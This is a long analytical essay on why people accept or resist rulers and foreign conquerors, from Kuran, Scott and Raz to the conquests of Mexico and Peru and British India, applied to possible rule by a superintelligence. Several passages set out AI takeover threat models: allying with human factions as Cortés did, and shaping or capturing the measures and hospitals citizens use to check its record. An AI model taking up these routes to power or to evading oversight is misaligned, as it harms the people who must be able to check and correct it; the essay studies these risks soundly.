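A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any quiet country. Testing it would require measuring private opinions before a revolution, when people have reason to hide them. Kuran also chose these revolutions because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often a quiet population secretly hates its ruler. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern proposed a different misjudgement in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, arguing that East Germans marched in 1989 because they overestimated their chances of success. In a review of the book, the political scientist Susanne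 Lohmann considered its survey data inadequate.

Revolts can mislead observers too. Kuran (1990) points out in *Private and Public Preferences* that someone who joins a riot shows only that they would rather riot than not. They may be following their friends, or protecting themselves against a new regime that now looks likely to win.

For a forecaster, quiet is therefore weak evidence of consent. Suppose a hated ruler faces a revolt in one year out of ten, and a liked ruler in one year out of a hundred. An observer who starts at even odds should be 52% confident that people like the ruler after one quiet year, and 97% confident after 35. But East Germany had roughly 35 quiet years between the revolt of 1953 and the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which, Lohmann notes, peaked at more than 300,000 people. The calculation is wrong because it assumes the years are independent, when the same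 fear can keep people quiet in all of them. A quiet year also reveals less when a ruler is better at preventing revolt, and it is no evidence of consent if a hated ruler can hold revolts down to one year in a hundred, the same rate as a liked ruler.

### Everyday resistance

The political scientist James C. Scott studied people who almost never revolt. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters had recently replaced much of the paid work that poorer families depended on. The poor gossiped about stingy landowners, worked slowly, stole sacks of rice and avoided some employers, but they did not riot or wreck the machines on any large scale. Women who transplanted rice seedlings quietly tried to boycott landowners who used the combines, but the boycott collapsed when the landowners threatened to bring in outside workers.

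Scott called these methods everyday forms of resistance. They need little planning, and each act is deniable because a slow worker may just be tired. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the "public transcript", how subordinates talk and act in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript" they share among themselves. He objected to treating compliance as belief. A peasant may bow to a landlord to stay safe, and a historian who reads only the landlord's papers will see only the peasant's public behavior.

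Scott and Kuran agree that obedience hides opinions, but they disagree about who is misled. In Kuran's account, subjects deceive one another as well as their rulers, so a revolt surprises both. Scott argues that villagers often know what their neighbours think. Both can be right about the same country, since people may know the opinions of thirty friends but not those of people in the capital.

Scott's approach risks counting too much as resistance. A hungry man who steals rice may have no quarrel with the landlord, and a researcher who expects hidden defiance can find it in any slow worker. The effects of small acts are also uncertain. They can seriously weaken a ruler if enough people repeat them, and Kopstein's *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* objects that the standard accounts of 1989 give intellectuals the leading role. But foot-dragging only matters to a ruler who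 needs the work, and the women in Scott's village lost their leverage as soon as someone else could plant the rice.

Scott conceded that subordinates might come to believe in an unjust order under certain conditions. One was that people were kept almost completely apart and closely watched, so that they had nowhere to speak freely. He thought this very rare, because few rulers could afford to watch everyone. Automated surveillance could make watching everyone cheaper.

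### Do disadvantaged people defend the system?

The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji think sincere belief in an unfair order is far more common than Scott did. In 1994 they introduced system justification theory, the idea that people are motivated to see the arrangements they live under as fair and natural. People find it distressing to believe they live under an injustice they cannot end, and less distressing to decide that the rich worked harder. So they may defend a system that disadvantages them.

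In 2003, Jost and other colleagues proposed a stronger version, which psychologists call the status-legitimacy hypothesis. They argued that disadvantaged people feel a sharper conflict between their own interests and their wish to think well of the system, and that under some conditions they may resolve it by defending the system even more than privileged people do. If so, in the town with automated waterworks, the dispatcher who lost her job might think more highly of the company's rule than its managers do.

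Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system*, tested the hypothesis on two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. The average effect was mostly close to zero or the reverse of the prediction. Brandt also tested whether inequality and civil liberties changed the result as the theory implied, and found weak, null or contrary evidence.

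In *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) later studied 12,788 people in 66 new samples from 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate, though the pattern varied between people and countries.

Exceptions may depend on which system people are judging. In New Zealand, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they did not rate the political system as a whole more highly, and Māori supported that system least.

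People who praise a society's ideals may be criticizing its failure to meet them. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that Americans of all statuses endorsed such ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the existing one. Low-status people were more likely to notice that the system fell short and to be dissatisfied with it.

These results count against the strong version of the theory much more than the basic one. If 70% of rich people and 60% of poor people call a system fair, the status-legitimacy hypothesis is wrong, but most poor people still support the system. Surveys also cannot fully rule out preference falsification, especially where criticising the government is dangerous.

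Based on the evidence, a ruler has little reason to expect that lowering people's status further will make them more loyal. But a ruler can take some comfort in the fact that people with higher status tend to approve of their rulers more and, like the town's mechanics, often have more leverage.

### When people accept outsiders

According to Hechter's theory of alien rule, whether people accept foreign rulers depends mostly on how well those rulers govern. In *Alien Rule* (2013), he argues that people can come to see foreign rulers as legitimate if those rulers fairly provide what people want from a government, such as security and honest courts. In his view, foreign rule has a bad reputation largely because foreign rulers have usually had little reason to govern well.

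One of Hechter's examples is medieval Genoa. Its leading families did not trust one another, so the city hired an outsider, called the podestà, to govern it. He was more acceptable because he had no relatives or allies in the city and so had less reason to favour one family. He served for a limited term and depended on the Genoese for his pay. Hechter also compares Taiwan and Korea, which responded differently to Japanese rule.

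Hechter's theory could easily become circular, because a defender can always say that a foreign government must have been unfair if people resisted it. A proper test needs separate measures of performance, such as taxes, crime and the treatment of locals in court, chosen before anyone looks at how much people resisted. A foreign government that scored well on these measures and still faced lasting, widespread resistance would be evidence against the theory, particularly if the resisters would have preferred worse government by their own people. It would also be evidence against the theory if acceptance stayed the same when government became much worse or much fairer.

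A lack of protest is poor evidence that people accept an effective government. Such a government is usually also good at policing, so people may be obeying it without accepting it. Good government can also make later resistance easier, because schools and newspapers help people organise.

A superintelligence would be about as alien as a ruler can be, but on Hechter's theory people might accept it if it ran the hospitals well and treated them fairly. The people of Genoa gave their podestà reasons to behave well. A superintelligence may lack such reasons, and if it needed nothing from the people it governed, it would have to be fair for some other reason.

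### Does knowing better give a ruler authority?

People might accept such a ruler even if it had no right to their obedience, or reject one that did, just as they have gladly obeyed tyrants and rebelled against decent governments.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's influential "normal justification thesis", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that a person normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trying to work out what to do yourself. Authority on this view is a service, as when a doctor who tells you to finish your antibiotics helps you do what your interest in recovering already gives you reason to do.

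Raz thought that such a directive should replace your own judgement, and an example shows why. Suppose a resident has to decide each day of a drought whether watering her vegetables will leave too little for the fire brigade. She is right 70% of the time, and the control system is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers. They disagree on 32% of days, and on those days the system is right about 89% of the time. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, she will be right 70% of the time instead of the 95% she would get by following it.

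This kind of authority has limits, which can differ from person to person. Raz noted that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. He also held that in some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. A program might be better than you at choosing whom you should marry and still have no authority over the choice.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Your neighbour may know much more than you do about nutrition, and you might be wise to take her advice, but she may not order you to follow it. Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A supporter of Raz can answer that Raz also required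 more than expertise, because following the expert must help you act better on your own reasons. But your neighbour's orders might pass that test, and many people would still deny that she has any right to give them.

A superintelligence would test both positions. Hardly anyone disputes that chess programs play better than people, and disagreement about who knows best might fade in the same way for medicine or flood control. Disagreement about whether the ruler had the right aims would be less likely to fade. Two people can agree that a system predicts the effects of a tax perfectly and still disagree about whether the tax is just. The residents could also appoint the system to rule, but then its authority would come at least partly from their decision.

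### When citizens cannot check the ruler

Rost considers Raz's theory of authority as a service the most promising route to legitimate rule by a superintelligence, because citizens would not need to follow the ruler's reasoning. They could judge the superintelligence by its record, as people judge central banks and public health agencies. As Rost reads Raz, though, the theory applies only where people can still assess that record independently.

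Two things could prevent this. First, citizens would have to compare what happened under the ruler with what would have happened otherwise, and a ruler that changes everything at once leaves them little to compare against. Second, the ruler could predict which measures people will use to judge it and shape the results. Checking the measures leads to a regress, because the ruler may understand better than anyone how well each one tracks what people value.

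Suppose the town's cases of waterborne illness fall from 200 a year to 20. The residents can be fairly sure the water has improved if a hospital outside the system's control counts the cases. They could also compare their town with a neighbouring one that doesn't have the system. They lose both checks if the system takes over the hospital and the neighbouring town.

Rost's argument is therefore stronger for some decisions than for others. People can often check a result that they could not have produced. For example, they can notice a flood without understanding how a pump works. They would find it much harder to judge a plan whose benefits arrive in sixty years, or one that trades liberty against safety in ways only the ruler can calculate. This suggests limiting the ruler's authority to matters where results are quick, visible and open to outside comparison. Those limits might not last,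 since each success would be a reason to give the ruler more to do.

Estlund's objection applies even if the checks work, because a perfect record would only prove that the ruler knows best. Rost adds John Rawls's requirement that citizens be able to understand and accept the reasons behind political power, and Jürgen Habermas's requirement that laws come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A superintelligence might fail the first because people could not follow its reasoning, and the second because it took no part in their discussions.

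Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements taken from such theories. The authority has a limited mandate that humans can in principle revoke. It fails four of the requirements for reasons inherent in the gap between its abilities and those of humans. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping the authority within its mandate and by making sure society could cope if the authority broke down. The other two failures concern giving people reasons they can understand and keeping them free from domination, and he thinks fixing these would require new moral theory.

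The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", the rule of people who supposedly know best, partly because no group had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. This objection would be much weaker against a superintelligence, which might have the knowledge, but its virtue would still be in doubt, and citizens would have as much trouble checking it as they would with human guardians.

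### How moral judgements could affect resistance

People have views about who has a right to give them orders, though few have read philosophers such as Raz or Estlund. Those views can change what people do even when the ruler's strength stays the same.

Kuran's model offers one route, through integrity. A person who merely dislikes a ruler can keep quiet with little discomfort, while someone who thinks the ruler has no right to rule may find silence shameful. In the earlier example, integrity counted twice as much as reputation, and a person with x = 0.7 spoke out only if they expected more than 10% of others to join. If integrity counts three times as much, the expected share S must exceed 2 − 3x, which is −0.1 for this person. They become an instigator, willing to speak out even if they expect to be alone, although their private preference has not changed.

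Shared rules also help people act at the same time. Higher water bills may annoy households at different times and to different degrees, but if the company cancels an election it had promised, everyone learns of it on the same day and can guess that others are angry too. Each resident then expects more people to protest. This works only if most residents think the election mattered, and polls on rule by AI can give at least a rough idea of how many people hold such views.

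Moral beliefs can also protect a ruler. Residents who think the control system is entitled to obedience may put up with a bad year, and may report a neighbour who sabotages a pump. A visible failure could quickly undermine that belief if it is based on the system's good results. Residents who hold it because they voted for the system and can vote it out have a reason to wait for the next election.

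## Historical cases of conquest and foreign rule

In the first half of the sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, and the Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean. The newcomers had tools that local people lacked or had in weaker forms. They also had much local help, usually because of quarrels that predated their arrival.

### Mexico and the Tlaxcalan alliance

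Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on whether a small AI could take over the world, takes these figures from Wikipedia. The Aztec empire had several million people and was a network of city-states that paid tribute to Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica people, and to two partner cities. Most of these states kept their own lords, so a lord who resented the tribute had soldiers he could turn against the capital.

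Tlaxcala, a confederation east of Tenochtitlan, paid no tribute to the Mexica, who with their allies had surrounded it and cut off its salt and cotton. Tlaxcala's army attacked the Spaniards in September 1519 and fought them for about two weeks. Horses and steel kept the Spaniards alive, but many were wounded and they could not replace the men they lost. The Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to destroy them. Other lords, led by Maxixcatzin, preferred to use them against the Mexica, and they made peace before the end of the month. The historian Ross Hassig argues that the Spaniards could break an enemy line and Tlaxcala's far more numerous troops could then exploit the gap.

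Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand Tlaxcalans. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and tried to rule through him. The following May, while Cortés was at the coast defeating a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, his deputy massacred nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway, losing several hundred men and probably more than a thousand Tlaxcalans.

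The survivors reached Tlaxcala with no cannon and almost no gunpowder. Mexica envoys offered the Tlaxcalans peace and trade if they abandoned the Spaniards, and Xicotencatl wanted to accept. The other lords rejected the offer, but they demanded concessions from Cortés in return for their help. According to testimony Tlaxcalans gave in the 1560s, he promised them a share of the plunder, freedom from tribute, control of neighbouring towns and a fortress in Tenochtitlan.

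That autumn smallpox swept through central Mexico. It killed Moctezuma's successor, and it also killed Maxixcatzin.

The Spaniards' most useful tools in the final campaign were 13 small sailing ships with guns, which broke the Mexica canoe fleet and cut the island off from food. A Spanish shipwright directed their construction in Tlaxcala, and about 8,000 porters carried them in pieces over the mountains to the lake. By then part of the ruling family of Texcoco, one of the capital's two partner cities, had changed sides. Kokotajlo puts the attacking army of May 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, which would make it roughly 1% Spanish. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors.

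The allies decided for themselves whether to keep fighting. Xicotencatl left the army that spring, and Cortés hanged him. When the defenders captured dozens of Spaniards at the end of June, many allied contingents went home to see who would win, and came back once it was clear the defenders could not follow up their success. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August.

Tlaxcala got only some of what it had asked for. The Spanish Crown demanded a yearly tribute of maize and did not let Tlaxcala rule its neighbours. But Tlaxcalans kept their own town government, and in 1535 the king promised never to hand their province to a private Spanish lord. They kept bargaining as long as the Spaniards needed soldiers and settlers. In 1591, about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved to the dangerous northern frontier in return for tax exemptions and the right to carry arms and ride horses.

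### Peru

Francisco Pizarro marched against the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir a few years earlier, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed them and captured Atahualpa.

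Horses, steel and the shock of gunfire decided the ambush in which the Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) calls the fighting in both Mexico and Peru deeply unequal, since one side had never faced steel weapons or guns. But 168 men could not have held an empire with weapons alone. For eight months Atahualpa's commanders obeyed the orders he gave from captivity because they feared for his life. The Spaniards killed him in 1533 and marched on the capital, Cusco, where many supporters of his defeated brother welcomed them as allies against Atahualpa's generals. The Huanca, a people the Incas had conquered, gave the Spaniards food, porters and soldiers. They recorded these contributions on knotted cords, which their lords later presented to Spanish courts when asking for a reward.

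Manco Inca, another brother, accepted the crown from Pizarro, then turned on him. In 1536 he besieged about 200 Spaniards in Cusco with an army of perhaps 100,000, while his forces in the mountains wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards in Cusco began the siege with fewer than 1,000 local allies and ended it with over 4,000, partly because two of Manco's brothers joined them. Many of Manco's soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant. Manco retreated to the forest, where his successors kept a small independent state until 1572.

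### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Merchants had traded across the Indian Ocean for centuries, mostly without warships. In *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution*, Carvalhal, Murteira and Lee de Jesus argue that the Portuguese Crown could enter these markets only by waging war. Afonso de Albuquerque, who led the Crown's most ambitious campaigns, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, aiming to control enough ports to decide who could trade.

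At sea the Portuguese often had better ships and heavier guns. In 1502 a Portuguese squadron of 18 vessels met about 90 ships off the south-west coast of India. Subrahmanyam and Parker describe how the Portuguese sailed past in a line, firing their big guns at the enemy's waterline, then turned round and did it again. The Indian ships also had many guns, but they were too small to break a hull.

The Portuguese advantage was not reliable. In 1508 a fleet from Egypt, with help from the Indian port of Diu, defeated the Portuguese at Chaul and killed the viceroy's son. The Portuguese beat the Egyptian fleet the next year, largely because Diu's ships abandoned it.

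On land the Portuguese had even less of an advantage, and de Jesus questions whether they had any superiority in land warfare in Asia. Albuquerque first took Goa with the help of Timoji, a Hindu sea captain who had suggested the attack. He lost the city to the sultan of Bijapur within months, and when he attacked again both sides had artillery. At Malacca, Chinese merchants with grievances against the sultan lent the Portuguese boats for the landing.

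Portuguese rule in these ports also depended on local people. Carvalhal et al. report that non-Europeans made up most of the troops in most Portuguese colonies, and that the administration in Asia often borrowed from local elites to pay for trade and war.

Indian rulers and merchants quickly acquired European weapons. In 1513 Albuquerque told his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany. By 1600 perhaps 5,000 European renegades were working for rulers in the region. Muslim merchants from Kerala put guns on their ships and kept trading with the Red Sea despite Portuguese attempts to stop them.

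### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, offered the three conquests as evidence that an AI system could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Some people who think about advanced AI assume it would need that much. The invaders began with a tiny share of the region's wealth and soldiers, and they knew little about the places they were invading. They also fought one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army during his campaign, and Pizarro's men fell into civil war.

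Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary for the Spanish conquest of Mexico but could not have been enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed away, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. He infers that the Spaniards must also have had what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning, meaning that they knew whom to befriend and when they could break a promise.

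Kokotajlo attributes this advantage to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, whereas the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but Kokotajlo suggests that higher intelligence might make up for this. It could also take power without an army of robots, by advising one group of humans in a struggle against others and ending up ruling through the winners.

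His conclusion is modest. He says that such a takeover is occasionally possible, and so less implausible than people think.

#### Disease

Readers soon objected that the conquests had succeeded mainly because of smallpox. Matthew Barnett, one of these readers, argued that native American societies had lost up to 90% of their people to disease, and that a society barely exists after such a loss. Kokotajlo replied that if invaders are outnumbered 10,000 to one and disease kills nine-tenths of their opponents, they are still outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett countered that an epidemic also destroys the chain of command, so a society may lose far more than 90% of its power.

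The timing of the epidemic supports Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and seized Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed people on both sides. The 90% figure also describes deaths over roughly a century, while the first epidemic killed perhaps a third to a half. Peru fits his argument less well, because the epidemic came before Pizarro and probably caused the civil war that he exploited. The Portuguese had no such help from disease, but they also conquered much less.

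Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading three histories. Before starting one of them, he recorded 80% confidence that after reading it he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and he did. However, he judged the prediction himself, and the book was a nineteenth-century history that relied heavily on Spanish accounts.

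#### Failed expeditions and hindsight

Kokotajlo's three examples are all famous conquerors who succeeded, so he could be accused of cherry-picking. He answers that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures.

The Spanish suffered quite a few setbacks in the Americas. In 1517 Maya fighters killed about half of a Spanish expedition of roughly a hundred men at Champotón. In 1528 about 300 Spaniards marched into Florida, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In Chile, the Mapuche destroyed Spain's southern towns after 1598 and stayed independent for more than two centuries.

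The claim that such conquests are occasionally possible still stands, but these failures lower any estimate of how often an attempt succeeds. They also suggest that the societies most at risk were those where an invader could take over a working system. The Aztec and Inca empires had a ruler to seize and subjects who were used to paying tribute, while the Mapuche had neither. Most modern states resemble the Incas more than the Mapuche in this respect.

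The Spanish conquests in the Americas took longer, and depended more on non-Spaniards, than the familiar story suggests. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) traces much of that story to letters in which conquistadors asked the king for rewards, and so had reason to exaggerate their own part. Restall rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men were responsible, because seizing the ruler and recruiting local allies were standard Spanish methods by 1519, and Africans and native Americans did much of the fighting. He also calls it a myth that the conquest was complete within a few years. Spaniards governed mostly through local lords, and large areas stayed outside their control for generations.

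Part of this supports Kokotajlo, since one would expect standard methods if experience mattered more than genius. Spanish control spread slowly, but he has argued that the important date is the last one on which people could still have driven the invaders out, which may come long before the invaders govern every village. For the Tlaxcalans, that date may have been August 1521, when Tenochtitlan fell and left them no other great power to join against the Spaniards.

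Restall's account is a stronger objection to describing these events as conquests by a small group. A large coalition destroyed the Aztec empire, and a small group within that coalition ended up in power. Kokotajlo knows this, and asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions as the Spaniards exploited local ones. He attributes this partly to the Spaniards' cunning and partly to their unity in the ways that mattered. A simpler explanation is that the Spaniards had overseas sources of men and supplies that nobody in Mexico could reach. Ships kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder from the Caribbean, and even after the heavy losses of 1520, Cortés soon had more soldiers than he had landed with.

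#### Were the Europeans stronger at all?

The political scientist Jason Sharman denies that Europeans were militarily superior in Asia and Africa before the industrial era. *Empires of the Weak* (2019) disputes theories that constant war at home gave Europeans superior armies, which they then used abroad. The large drilled armies that fought in Europe rarely went overseas. Europeans mostly sent small expeditions, which survived by finding allies and deferring to strong rulers. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, particularly emphasizes this deference.

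Until about 1700 the Mughal emperors of India had little to fear from Europeans, and in 1632 they drove the Portuguese out of the port of Hughli. Westerners were cautious in Japan too. According to HistoryNet, only the greatest European commanders, with a full army, could have hoped to win a major battle there around 1600.

Sharman probably understates the advantage that heavy guns gave the Portuguese at sea. Subrahmanyam and Parker consider the European artillery fortress useful everywhere, because local armies usually failed to take one. Carvalhal and his co-authors are less sure, and point out that the Portuguese relied on old-fashioned tower houses in one part of India.

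Kokotajlo can accept much of what Sharman says. If the Portuguese had no military advantage, their victories show even more clearly that a small force need not be overwhelmingly strong to win. When a commenter objected that Albuquerque had taken only ports, Kokotajlo replied that winning while heavily outnumbered was the point, and that Malacca was itself a state. But holding ports while deferring to the empires inland is much less than taking over a region. Mexico and Peru are much better examples of regional takeover, and the gap in weapons there was wide.

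### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The newcomers needed local help to govern as well as to conquer. The historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory on this in *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972). European states rarely wanted to spend much on their colonies, so a few officials had to rule millions of people. They could do it only with collaborators, such as chiefs who collected taxes, merchants who lent money and soldiers who fought for pay.

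Robinson described two bargains that had to hold at once. Collaborators had to get enough wealth, protection or office from the Europeans to make their help worthwhile. They also had to keep enough standing among their own people to deliver what they had promised. A chief who collected too much tax for a foreign governor might lose the obedience that had made him useful. Robinson argued that when Europeans ran out of collaborators, they either chose to leave or were forced to.

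In Emerson's terms, the collaborators had the leverage, because a regiment could do far more against the governor than a lone farmer who hated him.

#### Company rule in India

A StrategyPage review criticizes Sharman for not properly explaining how the British came to rule India. Robinson's theory explains this much better. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company, a British trading firm, had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. But Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's chief commanders, had agreed to hold his troops back, and the Company made him ruler in return. Indian bankers had joined the plot, and Indian credit helped pay for the Company's later wars. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India.

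The East India Company conquered and policed most of the subcontinent with sepoys, Indian soldiers trained and armed in the European way. By 1857 there were about 230,000 sepoys and about 45,000 European troops. Many Indians therefore already had the Company's weapons and knew how to use them.

Both of Robinson's bargains came under strain in the Bengal Army, the largest of the Company's three armies. In 1856 the Company annexed Awadh, home to many of the army's sepoys, and began requiring new recruits to serve overseas, which many high-caste Hindus believed would make them lose their caste. A rumour then spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. Since soldiers had to bite cartridges open, both Hindus and Muslims feared disgrace at home. In May 1857 troops at Meerut killed their officers and marched to Delhi. Of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments,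 all but twelve mutinied or were disbanded, and in much of northern India landowners, peasants and townspeople joined the revolt.

The British won partly because other collaborators stayed loyal, including most of the Madras and Bombay armies and many princes. Sikhs and other Punjabis enlisted in large numbers, some because they disliked the Bengal sepoys who had helped conquer Punjab a decade earlier. Britain could also send troops from elsewhere in its empire, so its power never depended only on Indians.

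After the Indian revolt of 1857, the British government replaced the East India Company and tried to make its rule less vulnerable to a loss of Indian support. It guaranteed the princes their lands, increased the proportion of European soldiers, recruited from groups that had stayed loyal, and kept most of the artillery away from Indian troops. A ruler that depends on people can thus reduce the leverage of any one group, but it still needs the support of some of them.

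British rule ended ninety years later in a way that partly fits Robinson's theory. By 1947, fewer than half of the roughly 1,000 top officials were British, and a mutiny in the Indian navy the year before had made the government doubt its forces. Britain was also nearly bankrupt after the Second World War and might have left anyway. Robinson's theory, like Hechter's, can become circular, because anyone can say after an empire has fallen that its collaborators must have left.

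### Taiwan and Korea under Japan

Japan acquired Taiwan in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and ruled both until 1945. Koreans resisted much more than the Taiwanese did. More than a million Koreans may have demonstrated for independence in the March First Movement of 1919, and exiles kept up the struggle from China and Russia. Taiwanese fighters resisted fiercely for the first few years, but in the 1920s the island's best-known political campaign was a series of petitions for a local parliament.

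In *Resistance to Alien Rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009), Hechter, Ioana Emy Matesan and Chris Hale examined why Korea resisted Japanese rule more than Taiwan did. They expected more people to be willing to organise resistance when a foreign ruler strips local elites of their authority and gives them little reason to cooperate. They also expected demand for self-rule to fall when the ruler governs fairly and effectively, as Hechter's wider theory of alien rule holds. They found that Taiwan's elites had better opportunities under Japan than Korea's did, and that Japan governed Taiwan more fairly. In both places resistance was strongest early in the occupation.

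Japan ruled both Taiwan and Korea, so foreign rule alone cannot explain why Korea resisted more. Korea had been a single kingdom for centuries, with a king whose loss people could mourn. Taiwan had been a frontier province of China, which ceded it to Japan by treaty, and people who refused to live under Japan had two years to move to the mainland. Each of these differences would predict more resistance in Korea even if Japan had governed both equally well. The study cannot show how much each one mattered.

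Comparing successive governments in one place is somewhat informative, because the place's earlier history stays the same. A Chinese government took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945, and many residents welcomed the end of foreign rule. Corruption and soaring prices followed, and in 1947 residents rose up against the new government, whose troops killed many thousands of people. Some Taiwanese began to speak well of the Japanese by comparison. This fits the claim that a government's performance can matter more than shared nationality, although many Taiwanese also saw the new officials as outsiders.

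### Copying the stronger side's tools

People facing a better-armed power can also try to acquire its tools, which changes the gap itself.

Māori in New Zealand adopted European firearms without a central state to direct them. From the 1810s they traded flax, potatoes and other goods for muskets, which they at first used mainly against one another. Hongi Hika, a northern chief, visited England in 1820 and came home with several hundred guns, so his rivals had to arm themselves or risk destruction. The wars that followed killed perhaps 20,000 people. Māori also added trenches and underground shelters to their hilltop forts to protect against gunfire. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders sheltered from a heavy bombardment and then drove back some 1,700 British troops, who lost more than 100 killed and wounded.

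The Māori forts were as much a new invention as a copy. Sharman argues that opponents who fought in their own way often gave Europeans more trouble than those who imitated European armies. But Māori could not make guns, and their soldiers had to go home to grow food, while Britain kept thousands of full-time troops in the field. The colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land.

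Japan copied Western institutions as well as Western weapons. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, reformers overthrew the old government in 1868. They sent students and officials abroad, hired a few thousand foreign experts, introduced conscription and built arsenals and railways. Japan already had a literate population, experienced administrators and a history of adopting Western firearms. The new army strengthened the state at home, where it crushed an 1877 rebellion by samurai who resented losing their privileges. Japan went on to defeat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and within two generations of the warships' arrival it was itself ruling Taiwan and Korea.

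Ethiopia bought most of the weapons it needed. Emperor Menelik II used income from ivory, coffee and other trade to buy rifles and artillery from several European countries. These included Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate, and France, which was willing to arm him partly because it was Italy's rival. At Adwa in 1896, he brought about 100,000 soldiers against some 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops and won decisively. But Ethiopia did not build the industry to keep up with European weapons, and in 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country within a year.

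In all these cases the copiers had something to trade, competing suppliers and enough time. The Aztecs had only two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital. By then they had learned some ways to counter cavalry, but they had no one to buy horses from.

Those who copied foreign technology were also as intelligent as the people they copied. Māori engineers could work out from a shell crater how deep to dig, and Japanese students could learn to design ships. A ruler whose advantage lay in its intelligence might use methods that nobody else could work out. People might still obtain a copy of a very capable AI system without understanding it, just as Ethiopian soldiers used rifles that their country could not manufacture, or they might get help from a rival system. Unlike a rifle, though, a copied superintelligence might have aims of its own. If a superintelligence had no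 rivals, people would have no one else to buy from, and if it kept improving, it could gain in months the kind of military advantage that Italy took forty years to gain over Ethiopia.

An elite would find its technology harder to protect than a far more capable intelligence would, because the elite depends on engineers and guards who can change sides, as European gunners did in India. If the elite replaced these people with machines, others could no longer copy its technology by winning over its staff.

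## How people have understood far more powerful strangers

People who met much more powerful strangers had to decide what the strangers were before they could sensibly fight, copy or bargain with them. According to a familiar story, they often took the strangers for gods and submitted. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) similarly predicts that people may credit artificial superintelligence (ASI) with godlike infallibility and accept its decisions without question. He argues by analogy, comparing ASI's abilities with traditional attributes of God such as omniscience. Past encounters can test the two parts of this claim separately, since people might call a stranger a god and still refuse to obey him.

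### Cortés and the returning god

The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that there is little evidence that anyone in Mexico seriously believed Cortés was the god Quetzalcoatl. In the best-known version of the story, Moctezuma took Cortés for the god and gave up his empire because Cortés happened to land in the year when the Mexica believed Quetzalcoatl would return from the east.

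Cortés's letters are the only surviving account that a participant certainly wrote during the conquest, and he never wrote that anyone took him for a god. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to claim it in print, in his history of 1552. The full story of Quetzalcoatl's return came later still. Townsend relies on Susan Gillespie, who studied sixteenth-century texts and found the story's elements scattered among different documents until the friar Bernardino de Sahagún brought them together in the *Florentine Codex* in the 1560s.

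The details also fit badly with the story that the Mexica took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl. Quetzalcoatl was not an especially important god in Tenochtitlan, but he was in Cholula, the only city in the empire to mount a concerted attack on Cortés during his march to the capital. In the *Codex*, the Mexica also take an earlier explorer for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, a year too early for the prophecy.

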